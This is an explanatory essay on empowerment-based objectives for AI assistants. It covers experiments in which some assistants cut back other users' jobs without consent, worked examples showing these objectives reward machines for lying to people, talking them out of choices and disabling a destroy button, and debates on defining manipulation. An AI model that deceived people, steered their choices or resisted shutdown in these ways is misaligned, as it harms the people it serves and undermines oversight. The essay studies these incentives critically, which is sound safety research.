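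In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single assistant based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while separate assistants that could message each other achieved 30 percent. Assistants based on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but Opus 5 never did.

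Runs with this kind of interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. A group total can therefore improve while one assistant overrides another person's decisions. The plain sum of empowerment has the same weakness.

Some of the harm came simply from unread messages. When groups placed a shared order, a single assistant honored one member's special request about twice as often as separate assistants did. The message with the request nearly always reached the assistant that placed the order, but often that assistant hadn't read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the assistant had read its messages. The assistant honored the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns with no changes. Better communication wouldn't have helped the bystander in the hallway, because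 the assistant's objective gave the bystander's wishes no weight.

Assistants may also affect people who don't have one. Economists have long worried about firms that advertise a low price and make their money from avoidable fees. If assistants help some customers avoid the fees, firms may raise the advertised price for everyone. Huang and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, using 30 simulated car-rental markets in which half the renters got an assistant. Language models played the renters, assistants and sellers.

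In the simulated markets, spending by renters without an assistant rose by $0.38, give or take $0.94, rather than the $3.60 per day that a simpler model had predicted. Renters with an assistant saved $8.70. Sellers raised their daily rates but also cut their fees, which helped everyone. When a different family of models played all the roles, fees were lower from the start, and renters without an assistant saved $4.70.

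Bystanders therefore don't always lose, and in this market the outcome depended largely on how the sellers set their fees. This result may not carry over to real customers, because the simulated renters read the fine print on more than 80 percent of days, while a field study of online shoppers found that at most 1 percent opened a license agreement.

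## Which reasons to manipulate people remain under such an objective?

Rewarding a car for another driver's options instead of its own progress removes its reason to make her brake. Other reasons to influence her remain, and they depend on how the designers measure options and how far ahead the car plans. Most of these reasons are inferred from the formulas, because hardly anyone has looked for them in experiments.

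### What the measure removes

Because empowerment is a channel capacity, it doesn't depend on what a person is likely to do. If the driver can reliably hold her speed, slow down or change lanes, her empowerment in that state is 1.585 bits, however likely she is to brake.

If a machine acts only once and its score is just a person's empowerment in the state it leaves her in, then a remark or feint that changes only what she does next can't change that score. The machine therefore gains nothing by biasing her choice. This follows from the definition and doesn't depend on how well training goes.

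The score doesn't favor any particular goal either. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a recommender can perform well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their tastes, but an empowerment objective doesn't reward predictability.

### Talking someone out of a choice

A machine that adds up scores over time can still have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a driver on a highway will take the next exit with probability 0.9. The road beyond the exit leaves her one option, which is worth 0 bits, and the highway leaves her four, which are worth 2 bits. Her expected empowerment after the junction is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 bits. If the car's software lowers the probability that she exits to 0.1, her expected empowerment rises to 1.8 bits. The score would be the same even if she lived just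 beyond the exit.

The software could lower the probability by mentioning real roadworks or by inventing some. The two methods would earn the same score if they worked equally well.

The software could also block the exit, for example by driving alongside her. To compare the two methods, we can add her one-step empowerment at the junction. With the exit open, she can leave or stay, which is worth 1 bit. The total over both moments is 1.2 bits if the software does nothing, 2.0 if it blocks the exit and 2.8 if it talks her out of leaving. Persuasion scores higher than blocking because an exit she could take but doesn't still counts as an option. Such an objective therefore discourages coercion more than it discourages persuasion.

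The same is true of the assistant that blocked a binding action because 1.585 + 1.585 bits was more than 2 + 0. It would score 2 + 2 bits if it could talk the person out of binding herself.

Designers can't simply dismiss this as a flaw, because they want assistants to plan ahead. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls for an assistant that acts now to help the person reach states where she will have high empowerment later. An assistant has to plan this way to clear a path through several blocks. It can also learn persuasion without an explicit model of the human. Du and colleagues' method treats the person's moves as part of the environment, so the assistant can discover by trial and error which of its actions change them.

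The closest thing to an observed case is the copilot that hovered instead of letting players land, though it overrode their commands rather than changing their minds.

### Making a decided person undecided

Effective empowerment, the information a person's actions carry about their outcomes as she behaves now, creates a different incentive, which is to weaken her preferences. Suppose a driver has two routes to work, each of which reliably takes her through a different town, and she picks the first nine times out of ten. Her effective empowerment is 0.469 bits. If a navigation app makes her indifferent, so that she picks each route half the time, it rises to 1 bit, although she has no new options. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, so an app that maximized capacity would have no reason to change her preference.

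Arbitrary choices can even score higher on this measure than reasonable ones. Suppose the driver always takes the coast road in dry weather and the valley road in wet weather. If the app's description of the state includes the weather, the state determines her choice and her effective empowerment is zero, whereas a driver who picks the road by tossing a coin each morning has 1 bit.

The strength of this incentive depends on how well the app can predict each user. If half its users always take one route and half always take the other, and the app can't tell them apart, it will measure 1 bit without influencing anyone. An app that has learned one person's habits can predict her choices well, so it has more to gain by making her less predictable. Personalization usually makes an assistant more useful, but it also strengthens this incentive.

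The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* avoids the problem during training because it cannot learn that a different suggestion would have made a programmer less predictable.

### When a false belief raises the score

Goal-attainment power depends on what people expect, so a machine that maximizes it has a reason to make promises. The machine can also gain by deceiving people if a false expectation would make them act more effectively.

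Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this. They expect that their machine might give people false beliefs about each other's behavior when true beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. They mention coordination problems and dilemmas in which individually sensible choices lead to a poor result for everyone. They offer no proof or experiment to support this hypothesis, but a small invented case shows how it could work.

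A fallen tree blocks the only road out for two neighbors, Ann and Bob. Each may need to get to any of four places on time, and each can either help clear the tree or wait for the other to do it.

| Who clears the tree | Chance that Ann arrives on time | Chance that Bob arrives on time |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Only Ann | 50% | 90% |
| Only Bob | 90% | 50% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

Ann does better by waiting if she expects Bob to clear the tree (90 percent against 80), and by clearing it if she expects him to wait (50 percent against 10). The same is true for Bob. When both know what the other will do, one of them clears the tree alone. With a reliability exponent ζ of 2, and ignoring delay, the person who clears it has a power of log2(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, and the person who waits has log2(4 × 0.9²) = 1.70 bits.

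Now suppose the machine tells each of them that the other is staying indoors. Both come out, and each has log2(4 × 0.8²) = 1.36 bits of power. Their combined power rises from 1.70 to 2.71 bits. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate score P, which gives more weight to people with little power, rises from −0.39 to 0.36 when ξ is 1. An honest outcome, in which each neighbor comes out with 80 percent probability and both know it, gives a P of only 0.13.

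The machine could achieve the same result honestly if it could get the neighbors to make a binding agreement. If it lies instead, Ann and Bob will meet at the tree, realize that it misled them, and trust it less. A machine that planned ahead would take this loss of trust into account, provided that its model of people included it. The incentive to lie is therefore strongest when people can't check the lie or the machine won't deal with them again.

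Even with only one person, the objective can reward deception if she makes mistakes. Suppose she meets 70 percent of her deadlines when her assistant states them correctly, and 95 percent when it states them a day early. If every goal on the list depends on meeting a deadline, the false dates raise her power by 2 × log2(0.95/0.7) = 0.88 bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that such effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's aggregate power. This defense assumes that the score captures everything that matters. Whichever neighbor would have stayed indoors has been lied to and has lost a 90 percent chance of arriving on time. The score has no separate term for making decisions based on the truth.

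Some of the influence this measure rewards is harmless or even welcome. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham let how reliably people choose vary with their situation, which gives the machine a reason to create situations in which people choose well. It could do that by teaching them or giving them accurate information.

### Pausing the machine and destroying it

Heitzig and Potham also analyze a machine with a pause button and a destroy button. One person has y bits of power while the machine is running and x bits while it isn't, where x is less than y. At each step, she pauses it with probability p and destroys it with probability q, if the buttons work. Each working button also gives her an extra choice, worth 1 bit. The machine chooses which buttons to enable.

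They conclude that for most values of these numbers, the machine disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the difference between y and x is too large. In their numerical example, y is 100, x is 90 and the machine values each step at 0.99 times the one before. Unless q is negligible, the machine then allows pausing only if p is below about 1 in 11.

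The proof seems to contain a mistake. Under the paper's definition of long-term power, the penalty for a state should halve with each additional bit of power (in the simplest case, where ξ times the parameter for inequality over time is 1). The proof instead applies an exponent to the number of bits. Correcting this preserves the general pattern but makes the machine much less tolerant. In the numerical example, the machine would allow pausing only if p were below about 0.1 percent.

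The table shows corrected thresholds for smaller losses of power. The last column is for a person who pauses the machine in 1 percent of steps.

| Power lost while the machine is off | Pause button works if p is below | Destroy button works if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any value | 0.17% |
| 2 bits | 34% | 0.07% |
| 3 bits | 14% | 0.04% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% | 0.01% |

The more a machine helps someone, the weaker its incentive to let her turn it off. This is worrying because people will depend most on the most capable machines.

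Heitzig and Potham treat p and q as fixed. If the machine could change them, it would score highest when both buttons worked and the person never pressed either. She would then have y + 2 bits, compared with y + 1 if the machine disabled the destroy button. Convincing her that she will never need the destroy button therefore scores higher than disconnecting it, just as talking the driver out of leaving scored higher than blocking the exit.

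They suggest that designers could make the machine assume that, at every step, there is a small chance it will break down or start minimizing people's power. The machine would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it, and presumably to value a working destroy button more. But people would get less of the help that works only while the machine is running.

### What the experiments can't show

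No published experiment seems to have tested whether machines trained to increase people's empowerment manipulate people who adapt to them. In the Lunar Lander study, real players adapted to a copilot that was still learning, but the copilot could influence them only through the thrusters, and the researchers measured landings and opinions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions a setting where the simulated user and the assistant learn together, but it reports task rewards, which can't show whether the assistant changed what the user was trying to do. Heitzig and Potham's grid experiment had one simulated person and a locked door. They call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to make their approach fail.

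The lack of reported manipulation is weak evidence of safety, since these assistants had few ways to manipulate anyone. A better test would let an assistant help only by choosing which of several messages a person sees before that person makes a choice. If the derivations are right, an assistant that maximizes capacity over many steps should learn to discourage choices that leave people with fewer options, and one that maximizes effective empowerment should learn to weaken people's preferences.

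### Comparing the remedies on the highway

Researchers have proposed several changes that might remove these incentives. To compare them, suppose the car's software has a fourth action, which is to open a second road beyond the exit, for example by getting a gate unlocked. The driver would then have two options there instead of one. The table shows each action's score, in bits, under five objectives.

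| Action | Options at both moments | Options at the junction only | Penalty for losses | Penalty for any change | Options at both moments, with her route held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Block the exit | 2.0 | 0 | −1 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| Talk her out of leaving | 2.8 | 1 | 0 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| Open a second road | 2.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 2.1 |

The first objective is ordinary maximization, which favors persuasion. The second has a short horizon that ends at the junction, so it gives the software no reason to talk the driver out of leaving, but also no reason to open the second road. The poor results of one-step training in the block simulation suggest that this is a serious drawback for an assistant. With such a short horizon, Heitzig and Potham's robot would have had no reason to fetch the key to the locked door.

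A short horizon also doesn't help with the other incentives. A person's habits and beliefs at the junction already affect her effective empowerment and goal-attainment power there, so a machine that can change them beforehand still gains by doing so.

### Preserving options instead of increasing them

The third and fourth objectives penalize the machine for changing what would have happened without it. They come from research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because its reward doesn't mention vases. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, in which the machine maximizes

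R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Q_i(s, a) is how much of another reward i the machine could collect in the future if it took action a in state s. The penalty is large when an action greatly changes the machine's ability to pursue other aims. The other rewards don't have to be well chosen. In the researchers' small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent side effects.

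*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares how easily the machine could reach each possible state and penalizes only losses in reachability. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats both methods as one family. They differ in which values they compare and in whether they count gains as well as losses.

Both methods measure what the machine can do, so using them to protect people means measuring what the person can do instead. The highway table does this with the driver's empowerment. A penalty for losses gives the software no reason to talk her out of leaving the highway, because keeping her there is not rewarded, and a penalty for any change discourages the software from doing so. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly says that penalizing gains as well as losses helps avoid incentives to manipulate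 particular capabilities or to preserve them.

Penalizing gains also affects whether a machine prevents its own shutdown. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the machine would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the switch. Versions that penalized only losses disabled the switch, because staying on didn't reduce any of the machine's abilities. The full version left it alone, because staying on would have greatly increased the machine's abilities compared with doing nothing. The same should hold for a penalty based on a person's power, since a machine that prevents its own shutdown keeps her at y bits when she would otherwise have had x.

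#### What to compare with

These results depend on the baseline used for comparison. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. When the penalty compared the present with the starting state, the machine took the sushi off the belt, because eating it couldn't be undone. For the same reason, a car that compared the driver's options with those she had at the start would try to stop her from leaving the highway.

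Comparing the result with a world in which the machine had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. In a second test, the machine earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt. It then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the machine, so leaving it intact counted as a deviation. To solve this, the researchers compare each action only with doing nothing at that step.

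Heitzig and Potham suggest a limit for an assistant with a particular user, which rules out actions expected to reduce people's aggregate power. The limit compares people's future power with their present power, not with the power they would have if the assistant did nothing. It therefore has the same problem as the sushi example. If the driver is about to give up most of her options on her own, the assistant breaks the rule by doing nothing.

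Persuasion is also hard to catch by comparing single steps, because a remark made now may have no effect until the driver reaches the exit. Turner and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the off switch and solved it by simulating what would happen some steps later, both with the action and without it. To do this for a remark, the car would need to predict what the driver will do if it speaks and if it stays silent. That requires a human model, which designers hoped to avoid by scoring options.

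The total number of options is also the wrong thing to preserve. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment can stay the same if a machine makes one state unreachable and another reachable. A car that closed the driver's road home and opened a road to a shopping mall would incur no penalty if the penalty were based on her total empowerment. The loss would count if the penalty were calculated separately for each destination.

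#### What preservation costs

If designers penalize every change, freeing a trapped person can incur the same penalty as trapping a free one. If they penalize only losses, the machine can free the trapped person without penalty but isn't rewarded for doing so. In Turner and colleagues' grids, the machine never completed its task when the penalty weight λ was above 1, because completing the task ended the run and removed any chance of earning other rewards.

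Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the passenger doesn't count as a side effect.

Preservation therefore suits a machine that already has another task, such as a car that must reach its destination without restricting other drivers. It makes less sense as the main objective of an assistant, whose job is to change things for someone.

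### Ignoring effects that run through a person's choices

The last objective in the highway table comes from Farquhar and colleagues. Designers first identify the "delicate" part of the world, which the machine shouldn't use as a means to an end. They then train the machine only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through this part. The machine evaluates each action as if the delicate part turned out as it would have after some default action, such as doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues' frozen model of a user's preferences is a special case.

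Their simplest example is a machine trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the machine can push them into a river. An ordinary machine pushes the person in and takes the short way. A machine with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. If the person has fallen into the river for another reason, it takes the short way.

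In the highway example, the software assumes that the driver will take the exit with probability 0.9 whatever it says to her, so talking her out of leaving is worth no more than doing nothing. Opening a second road beyond the exit is worth 0.9 bits more than doing nothing, while adding a fifth option to the highway is worth only 0.03 bits more. The software therefore has a reason to help her where she is already going, which is a better result than any of the other objectives achieve.

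However, the designers have to choose the delicate part carefully. Suppose they hold fixed what the driver wants to do, rather than the route she takes. Blocking the exit then scores 2.0 bits, because she would try to leave, fail and stay on the highway with four options. If the software couldn't open a second road, it would block the exit. It would still have an incentive to coerce the driver, even though it no longer had one to persuade her.

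Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. Path-specific training slowed this change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15 percent to training time. But the training didn't stop the change, and even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat. A machine can influence people without an incentive to, so the method is safe only where unintended influence does little harm. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly resistant, because people already encounter many different influences on them.

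The main drawback is that the machine also ignores good effects on people's choices. Suppose the road beyond the exit is flooded. A warning would help the driver only by changing her route, but the software holds her route fixed, so it gives the warning no value. The same is true of teaching and advice. If the designers of a goal-attainment machine made people's beliefs delicate, they would remove its reason to make its promises known along with its reason to lie to Ann and Bob.

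The method also requires knowing what the person would have done by default. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when decisions span several steps, experiments alone can't isolate the effect of an action along one path. The software also needs a simulator or further assumptions, so it again needs a human model.

### Maximizing less, and penalizing lies

Heitzig and Potham want their machine to use soft maximization rather than always choose the action with the highest score. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r × score), where β_r determines how strongly it favors high scores. They intend this to limit the damage if an action scores well only because the measure misses something important.

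In the highway example, using the score for both moments and a β_r of 1, the software talks the driver out of leaving 40 percent of the time, opens the second road 24 percent of the time, blocks the exit 23 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. With a β_r of 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, it talks her out of leaving 87 percent of the time and opens the road 8 percent of the time. A low β_r makes persuasion less common, but mostly by making the software act more randomly. The software still persuades the driver more often than it gives her useful help, and it blocks the exit almost as often as it helps.

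Heitzig and Potham suggest deterring deception about other people with a penalty on the divergence between what people believe about each other's behavior and how they actually behave. In the fallen tree example, suppose the machine convinces each neighbor that the other has only a 10 percent chance of coming out, when both are certain to. The divergence is 3.32 bits per person, or 6.64 in total. The lie raises P by 0.74, so a penalty of 0.12 per bit would be enough to deter it.

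But a smaller lie would also work. Each neighbor comes out if the other seems less than 80 percent likely to, so the machine could tell each of them that the chance is 79 percent. The divergence is then only 0.68 bits in total, and deterring the lie takes a penalty of about 1.1 per bit. With a weaker penalty, the machine would learn to tell smaller lies, which are also harder to notice.

This penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so it would not apply to the assistant that states deadlines a day early. The penalty may also reduce privacy. Heitzig and Potham see it as an advantage that the machine would share its model of human behavior with people, but that could mean telling Ann what it has learned about Bob's habits. The machine can also reduce the divergence either by correcting what Ann believes about Bob or by getting Bob to behave as Ann expects.

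## Can a machine protect people's choices without a definition of manipulation?

Many more new employees join a pension plan when their company enrolls them unless they opt out than when it asks them to opt in, even though they have the same two choices under either policy. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this kind of change a nudge, because it predictably alters what people do without forbidding an option or making one much more expensive. They call the general approach libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards what should be good for them but lets anyone refuse.

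A machine can steer people while leaving every option in place. Suppose designers reward a shopping assistant for selling subscriptions and penalize it for removing options. The assistant can keep every option on the screen and preselect the one that sells the most subscriptions.

### What a count of options leaves out

Suppose an employee would join a pension plan with probability 0.1 if she had to opt in and 0.9 if she were enrolled unless she opted out. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because she can reliably choose either option. Her effective empowerment is 0.469 bits in both cases, because it depends on how predictable her choice is, not on which option she favors. Changing the default therefore reverses her most likely choice without changing either score.

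Goal-attainment power is more sensitive to defaults. Suppose employees who want to depart from the default forget to send in the form 30 percent of the time. Under opt-in, someone who wants to join succeeds 70 percent of the time, and someone who wants to stay out always succeeds. Under opt-out, the figures are the other way around. With a reliability exponent of 2, an employee's power is log2(0.7² + 1²) = 0.58 bits under either default. If the company made everyone tick a box to join or stay out before starting work, each employee would be certain to get either outcome if they wanted it, and their power would be 1 bit.

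A machine that maximized this measure would therefore ask people to choose, which is sensible when answering takes little time or effort. But if the machine had to set a default, the measure would give it no reason to pick the one most people want. Thaler and Sunstein would pick that default, which requires knowing something about what people want.

Philosophers mostly define manipulation by how an influence works. Some define it as hidden influence, which a person would resist or at least reconsider if she noticed it. Others define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear or inattention. A pension default is hard to classify. A company can announce it openly, but it still works mainly because people don't get around to filling out the form to change it.

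Measures of options don't capture these differences. Explaining the plan's tax advantages and falsely warning that it is about to close would score the same if they worked equally well, just as real and invented roadworks did on the highway.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, try to include what these measures leave out. They build on Sen's work on capabilities and define a person's freedom as everything she could do or be, given her resources and her ability to use them. Expanding that freedom counts as assistance only if it lets her advance her own life plans and respects her basic rights. They use this framework to separate assistance from unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. But they don't intend software to apply these criteria automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries, so people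 would still have to make the judgments that designers hoped to avoid by scoring options.

### Could a machine do without knowing what people value?

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the most ambitious case for avoiding those judgments. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so good plans for very different goals begin with similar steps. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. If this is true, a machine that helps people gain these things will serve their goals even without information about what those goals are.

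Cannell adds that a selfish AI would need nearly the same machinery as an altruistic one. Both would predict possible futures and estimate empowerment in each, differing only in whether they measure their own or other people's. He concludes that a technical problem serious enough to ruin the altruistic version would probably ruin the selfish one too. As early evidence, he cites the door and corridor tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues.

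The convergence applies mainly to the early part of a plan. Two people with opposite aims may both want money at first, but they will spend it differently. Cannell accepts this and suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The machine would then still need to infer some of what people want.

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Children play long before they have any reason to think it will give them more control over their lives. An AI that maximized empowerment would therefore pursue different things for people than they want for themselves. Cannell replied that evolution gave people curiosity, playfulness and a desire for status because these drives tend to increase empowerment, even if people don't consciously seek it.

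This may explain where people's desires came from, but it doesn't answer the objection. Someone in pain wants it to stop even if relief would leave her with the same options.

Byrnes also asked how the formula would distinguish between two things an AI could do on Monday. It could gather resources to give to a person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash her to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday she gathers more resources herself. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people could earn the money faster than a brainwashed person. If so, brainwashing her would be unnecessary, but the objective still wouldn't penalize it. The answer also doesn't address spending, which the AI would still have a reason to discourage.

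In his essay, Cannell openly expects an AI to use "clever words" early on to move people towards greater empowerment, and eventually to change some aspects of their minds. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest because of instrumental convergence. But he is assuming that people would want more empowerment, which is the point in dispute.

### Why better prediction blurs the line

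Byrnes (2026) developed a more general objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. (An ontology is a view of what exists, and corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it.) He observes that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence. In the ordinary sense, empowering someone means helping her get what she wants. If the machine can also change what she wants, it can succeed by making her want whatever is easiest to provide. Designers therefore need to distinguish manipulation from good counsel, which can also change a person's goals.

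According to Byrnes, people distinguish manipulation from other influence by tracing an action back to someone's free will. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, we say Bob is the real cause. This treats a free choice as uncaused, but what people want always has earlier causes, such as hunger or a conversation the day before. Byrnes adds that people also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

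A machine with a poor model of people can leave a decision to someone in the sense that it can't predict what she will decide. A machine with an excellent model can predict how each remark would change her wishes and what she will want if it stays silent, so whatever it does, it is in effect choosing what she will want. Byrnes expects that a rule against manipulation would then no longer constrain a machine that also had some other goal. The machine could gradually shift people's wishes towards that goal while classifying everything it did as helpful advice. He points out that people who are good at influencing others rarely describe themselves as manipulators either.

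Effective empowerment shows the same effect. For the driver with two routes to work, it falls from 0.469 bits to 0.081 if the navigation app learns to predict her route each day with 99 percent confidence, although nothing about her has changed.

Channel capacity doesn't depend on what she wants, so the part of Byrnes's argument that relies on defining empowerment as getting what one wants doesn't apply. But as the highway example showed, a machine that plans ahead can still gain by talking someone out of a choice.

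Byrnes considers several ways around the problem. Penalizing large impacts doesn't help, because a true statement can change someone's goals as much as a lie can. He thinks attainable utility preservation relies on the same mistaken picture of free choice. He is more sympathetic to a machine that informs people but has no preference about what they end up wanting. However, he thinks an AI can't explain a difficult new idea unless it is trying to make the listener understand, and that beliefs are hard to separate from desires.

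One commenter suggested that the AI could try to get people to understand the evidence fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. This seems a reasonable target for a tutor or adviser, but the AI would still have to decide which evidence to present.

### Can anyone draw the line?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that any capable mind may have to solve this problem internally. One general way for a mind to solve hard problems is to split them into smaller ones and give each to a part that can plan. One part could then reach its subgoal faster by taking over another part and redirecting it. A mind whose parts kept doing this couldn't carry out complicated plans, so the parts of a capable mind must somehow avoid manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is a natural way to achieve this, which people may already use without being able to describe it,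 but he admits that his argument doesn't show what it is.

Byrnes doubted that human minds have such separate parts. He argued that someone hurrying to dry a sweater before going out remembers that she wants to look nice, so she won't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth countered that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and lose sight of its purpose.

Even if Wentworth is right about minds, a machine might not treat people the same way. When one part of a mind hijacks another, the whole mind performs worse and so has a reason to prevent it. A machine that manipulates a user may not perform any worse. The parts of a mind also get their subgoals from a larger plan, while a person may still be working out what she wants.

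Cannell replied that an AI that maximizes people's empowerment might still manipulate them if that were the best way to increase their long-term potential. He considers this a trade-off that any approach to building safe AI will face, as parents do with their children. He may be right that rival approaches have the same problem, but he is conceding that the objective doesn't protect people from manipulation by itself.

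Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, gave the most practical answer. In 2024, he had proposed comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalizing the AI for any difference. Byrnes objected that this would rule out telling people simple facts. Harms replied that the penalty covers only what a person ultimately cares about, not their plans for getting it. The AI may tell someone that a store is closed, which changes where they go, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then added a note to his essay saying he might have overstated the objection, but he said he still didn't know how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he studies.

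This distinction would help in the highway example. Harms's penalty would allow software to warn the driver that the road beyond the exit is flooded, because the warning changes her plan and not her values. Software that held her route fixed assigned no value to warning her. But the penalty alone would also allow the software to lie about roadworks, since that lie changes only her plan, so a separate rule about honesty would be needed. The penalty would also discourage some conversations that people are glad to have had, as Harms acknowledged in his original proposal with the example of talking about the history of philosophy.

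Another commenter proposed testing whether the result of a conversation depends on who the machine is talking to. A manipulator adapts its arguments to each listener but always gets the same answer. Suppose an assistant helps people choose between two cities, and each city suits half of them. The outcome carries 1 bit of information about the person if the assistant sends everyone to the city that suits them, and none if it sends everyone to the same city.

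This test is attractive because it needs no theory of free will, but its scores can be too low or too high. An honest flood warning scores 0 bits because it sends every driver the same way. An assistant that sends each person to the wrong city scores 1 bit, because the outcome still depends on the person.

Abram Demski suggested asking whether people trust the process that changes their minds. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their wishes as legitimate. He proposed training an AI to predict what people would conclude through a slow process they trust. Byrnes found "legitimate" a more helpful word than "not manipulating", but thought it stood for a complicated mixture of wishes rather than a precise concept.

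### Measuring how much a person is shaped

These replies try to separate good influence from bad. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, address a simpler question, which is how much an agent's surroundings influence it at all. They define plasticity as the information that an agent's observations carry about its later actions:

P = max over e of I(O → A),

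where O is what the agent observes, A is what it does, and e ranges over the environments under consideration. The arrow stands for directed information. At each step, it measures how much the observations so far reveal about the next action that the agent's own past actions don't already reveal, and then it adds up these amounts.

Empowerment measures influence in the other direction, from actions to observations. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, when both refer to the same environment and period. If the environment is another agent, as in two-player poker, one player's plasticity is the other's empowerment. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, notes on a talk by Abel, Hadi (2026) gives the example of a violinist in a jam session. Her empowerment is how much her notes affect what the others play, and her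 plasticity is how much she responds to them.

The same holds for a user and an assistant that interact only with each other. Salge and Polani proposed that a robot maximize its own empowerment in place of self-protection. Such a robot could therefore gain by making the people around it easier to influence.

Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period has a limit, which depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. The limit prevents both from being at their maximum, but below it, an agent can gain more of one without losing any of the other.

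Suppose an assistant recommends one of two restaurants at random, and a user follows the recommendation nine times out of ten. Her plasticity is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It would be 1 bit if she always followed the recommendation and zero if she ignored it. Her plasticity would be the same whether or not the recommendations were honest.

If the assistant recommended the same restaurant every time, the figure would be zero and the assistant would appear to have no influence, even if everybody went there. Abel and colleagues note that plasticity is always zero in a fully deterministic environment, because nothing the agent observes could have been different. To measure the assistant's effect, researchers would have to vary its recommendations, as they do in a randomized experiment.

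Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations affect an agent's policy instead of its actions. This is close to the distinction Harms drew. If someone's policy is to go elsewhere when a store is closed, hearing that it's closed changes her action but not her policy. Stories about pigs might change the policy itself. But researchers can't observe a real person's policy directly, and both education and brainwashing would change it.

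Minimizing people's plasticity would also be a bad goal. In the discussion Hadi describes, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that a caregiver tries to maximize a child's empowerment over the long term. Children start with little control and a great capacity to learn, so a caregiver who avoided influencing them couldn't help them gain control later. In the same discussion, Abel said that his framework leaves out goals and intentions. It can show how much influence an assistant has, but people have to decide whether that influence is good.

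### A few seconds on the road, months of conversation

Byrnes is mainly worried about machines that can influence people over long periods. The problem is much easier for a car that plans only a few seconds ahead. In that time, it can change where another driver can go and what she expects, but hardly what she values, such as avoiding a crash. The car's designers can preserve her freedom to maneuver without deciding what counts as good advice. They would still have to prevent deception, such as a feint towards her lane that makes her brake. A rule against moving or signaling towards a lane the car doesn't plan to enter would prevent that.

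The car's effective horizon may be longer than its planner's. If engineers compare software versions over months and keep whichever gets through traffic fastest, they may select one whose driving has led local drivers to give way, even if no single plan extends months ahead.

Conversational assistants have more time and a more direct way to change what people think. Byrnes declines to apply his argument to language models, because he studies a different kind of AI. He says many people who work on language models would see an obvious solution, which is to train them on human judgments of which interactions are good. He worries that an AI could gradually shift those judgments too. In the thumbs-up data that Sharma and colleagues studied, users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average, which suggests a more immediate problem with training on human judgments.

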